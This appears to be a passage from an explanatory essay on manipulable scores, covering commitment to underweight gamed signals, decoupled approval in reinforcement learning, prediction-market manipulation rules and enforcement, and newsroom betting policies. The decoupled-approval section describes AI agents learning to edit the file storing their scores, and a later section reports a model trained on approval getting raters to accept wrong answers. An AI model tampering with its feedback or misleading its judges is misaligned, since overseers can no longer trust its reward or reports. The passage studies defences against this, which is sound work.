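If people can manipulate the score a source produces, a buyer can reduce the manipulation by promising to give the score less weight than it will deserve. Frankel and Kartik showed this in their 2022 follow-up to *Muddled Information*.

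The benefit is easy to calculate in the model described earlier. If the buyer commits to a weight *β*, an answer looks as convincing as *η* + *sβγ*, where *η* is its quality, *γ* is the answerer's gaming ability and *s* is the stakes. The buyer estimates quality as *β* times that amount. When *η* and *γ* are independent, with means of 0 and variances of 1, the average squared error of the estimate is

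(1 − *β*)² + *s*²*β*⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real quality, and the second is the error from polish. At stakes of 1, the weight would settle at 0.68 without a promise, and the total error would be 0.32. Promising the best weight, 0.59, reduces the error to 0.29. At stakes of 10, the best promise lowers the weight from 0.20 to 0.16 and the error from 0.80 to 0.77. A buyer who ignored the answers completely would have an error of 1, so at high stakes the promise recovers very little of the lost information.

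The buyer also has to keep the promise to use a weight of 0.59. Once the answers are in and nobody can polish them further, a weight of 0.68 would give a better estimate. If answerers expect the buyer to switch to 0.68, they will polish as much as before. Publishing a fixed formula before anyone answers is one way to make the promise believable. The result is mathematical, and how much it would help in a real answer market depends on how much answerers differ in gaming ability, which the buyer usually can't observe.

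### Separating feedback from the actions that could influence it

An AI agent that works on a computer may be able to alter its own feedback, for example by editing the file that stores a rater's scores. *Decoupled approval* is a training method that removes the reward for doing this. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

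Suppose an agent is equally likely to answer a question honestly or to tamper with the file that records its score. The judge would score the honest answer 1 and the tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the recorded score. In ordinary training, the agent gets a reward of 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently. It carries out one and asks the judge to score the other, and training changes only how often the agent chooses the action the judge scored. Half the time, the action carried out is tampering, so on average 5 points are added to the score of whichever action the judge is considering. Honesty now averages 6 and tampering 5. The false points raise both scores equally, so the difference between them is the 1 point that the judge intended.

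Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where agents could interfere with the objects that carried their feedback. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to do so, while those trained with decoupled approval generally learned the intended task.

The protection depends on tampering affecting all scores alike. If the agent could edit the file so that only tampering received the extra 10 points, honesty would average 1 and tampering 5. The judge's task is also harder, because the judge has to evaluate an action without seeing what it leads to. Decoupled approval protects only the channel between the judge and the agent, so if the judge actually prefers a padded answer to a careful one, the agent will still learn to pad.

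### What regulators, exchanges and newsrooms require

US law already requires something like the check before launch. According to InGame, a gambling news site, exchanges must follow 23 core principles, one of which is to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In March 2026 CFTC staff reminded exchanges that this applies to event contracts. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the staff consider contracts on the combined performance of many players over a season safer than contracts on one player's statistics. Exchanges also have to monitor trading in real time.

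The staff went further on 22 September with an advisory on "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a certain word, attend an event or physically interact with another person. *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (Randall, 2026) reports that the staff now presume these contracts are open to manipulation unless the exchange shows otherwise. They will ask whether the person being bet on has legal or professional duties that would deter cheating, whether others could put pressure on that person, and whether the public can verify what happened. They will also check whether the exchange has surveillance and position limits suited to the contract. The advisory does not ban the contracts or create new legal duties.

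These are sensible questions, but the presumption concerns people whose own conduct decides a bet. A reporter whose article decides one can face the same pressure, as Fabian did, and it is not clear that the advisory covers reporters. The CFTC's reach is also limited. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*, Polymarket has both an international platform, which technically bars Americans, and a newer US operation that the CFTC regulates.

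Enforcement has begun on a small scale. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union Event Contract* (2026) describes the CFTC's first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market, settled on 31 July. The CFTC found that Santos, a former congressman, had bet on his own attendance at the president's annual address while posting misleading statements to move the price. According to Randall, he gave up $17,569.98 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. If those payments were the only consequences, such manipulation would still be profitable on average when the chance of getting caught was below about 50%. The ban and the publicity add to the deterrent, but the CFTC's enforcement division has had fewer than 100 people to watch a market with more than 1,600 event contracts. Shaw's *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on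 Prediction Markets* (2026) argues that the regulators are too friendly to the industry and are misapplying the law.

Exchanges have their own rules. In March 2026, Polymarket's US exchange published market integrity rules and Kalshi announced new safeguards against insider trading and manipulation in politics and sport (Venable, *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny*, 2026). Kalshi has also taken action against two traders for alleged manipulation (Swope and Davidson, *Prediction Market Surveillance*).

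Bloomberg Government reports that, besides barring insiders, Kalshi checks customers' identities and uses software to flag unusual trades and people who win too often. Flagging frequent winners works better against repeated cheating than against a single corrupt bet. It also produces false alarms. If 243,000 people (about as many as traded the five-minute Bitcoin contract) each make ten bets at even odds, around 240 of them will win all ten by luck.

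Some newsrooms now restrict betting by their staff. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, had always forbidden employees to profit from inside information, but it amended its code of ethics to address prediction markets specifically. It said it knew of no such betting by its staff. Vincent describes the new rule as a ban on taking part in these markets. Tofel, in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*, argues that every newsroom should address them in its conflict-of-interest policy.

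Banning staff from betting removes a reporter's own reason to slant a story, with little burden on the newsroom. It can't stop an outsider from offering a bribe or making a threat, and it doesn't cover the employer's interests. The Associated Press is one of the sources Kalshi uses to settle its golf contract, and ProPublica lists it among the news organisations that have deals with Kalshi. Such a deal may make a news organisation reluctant to object when bets start to depend on its reporting, though it doesn't obviously reward one verdict over another. Tofel says newsrooms with these deals should always tell their audiences how they benefit.

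### When the source is sincerely wrong

Most of these measures work by changing an attacker's profit, so they do little about a judge who is biased without knowing it. Hiding the stakes helps if the bias comes from knowing who benefits, but not if the judge likes long answers. An audit can expose either kind of bias if the auditor doesn't share it and can reliably check the answer.

Taking the median of several judges' verdicts improves on a single judge only when each judge is right more often than wrong. Adding judges can make matters worse when the answerer usually fools them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted 65% of the wrong answers on one reading task after the model had trained on approval. If five such raters judged each wrong answer and made independent mistakes, their majority would accept about 76%.

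When a judge is outmatched, the designer can provide help, such as a critic who points out errors, or check a small random sample of answers much more thoroughly. Suppose specialists take a full day to establish the truth about 2% of the accepted answers. Their findings can show that the judge's error rate is rising, though they won't correct the other 98%. The designer can then reduce the rewards or stop training. On questions that even the specialists can't settle, the designer has no such warning and can only keep the rewards small, which does little to deter an AI system whose attempts take almost no effort.
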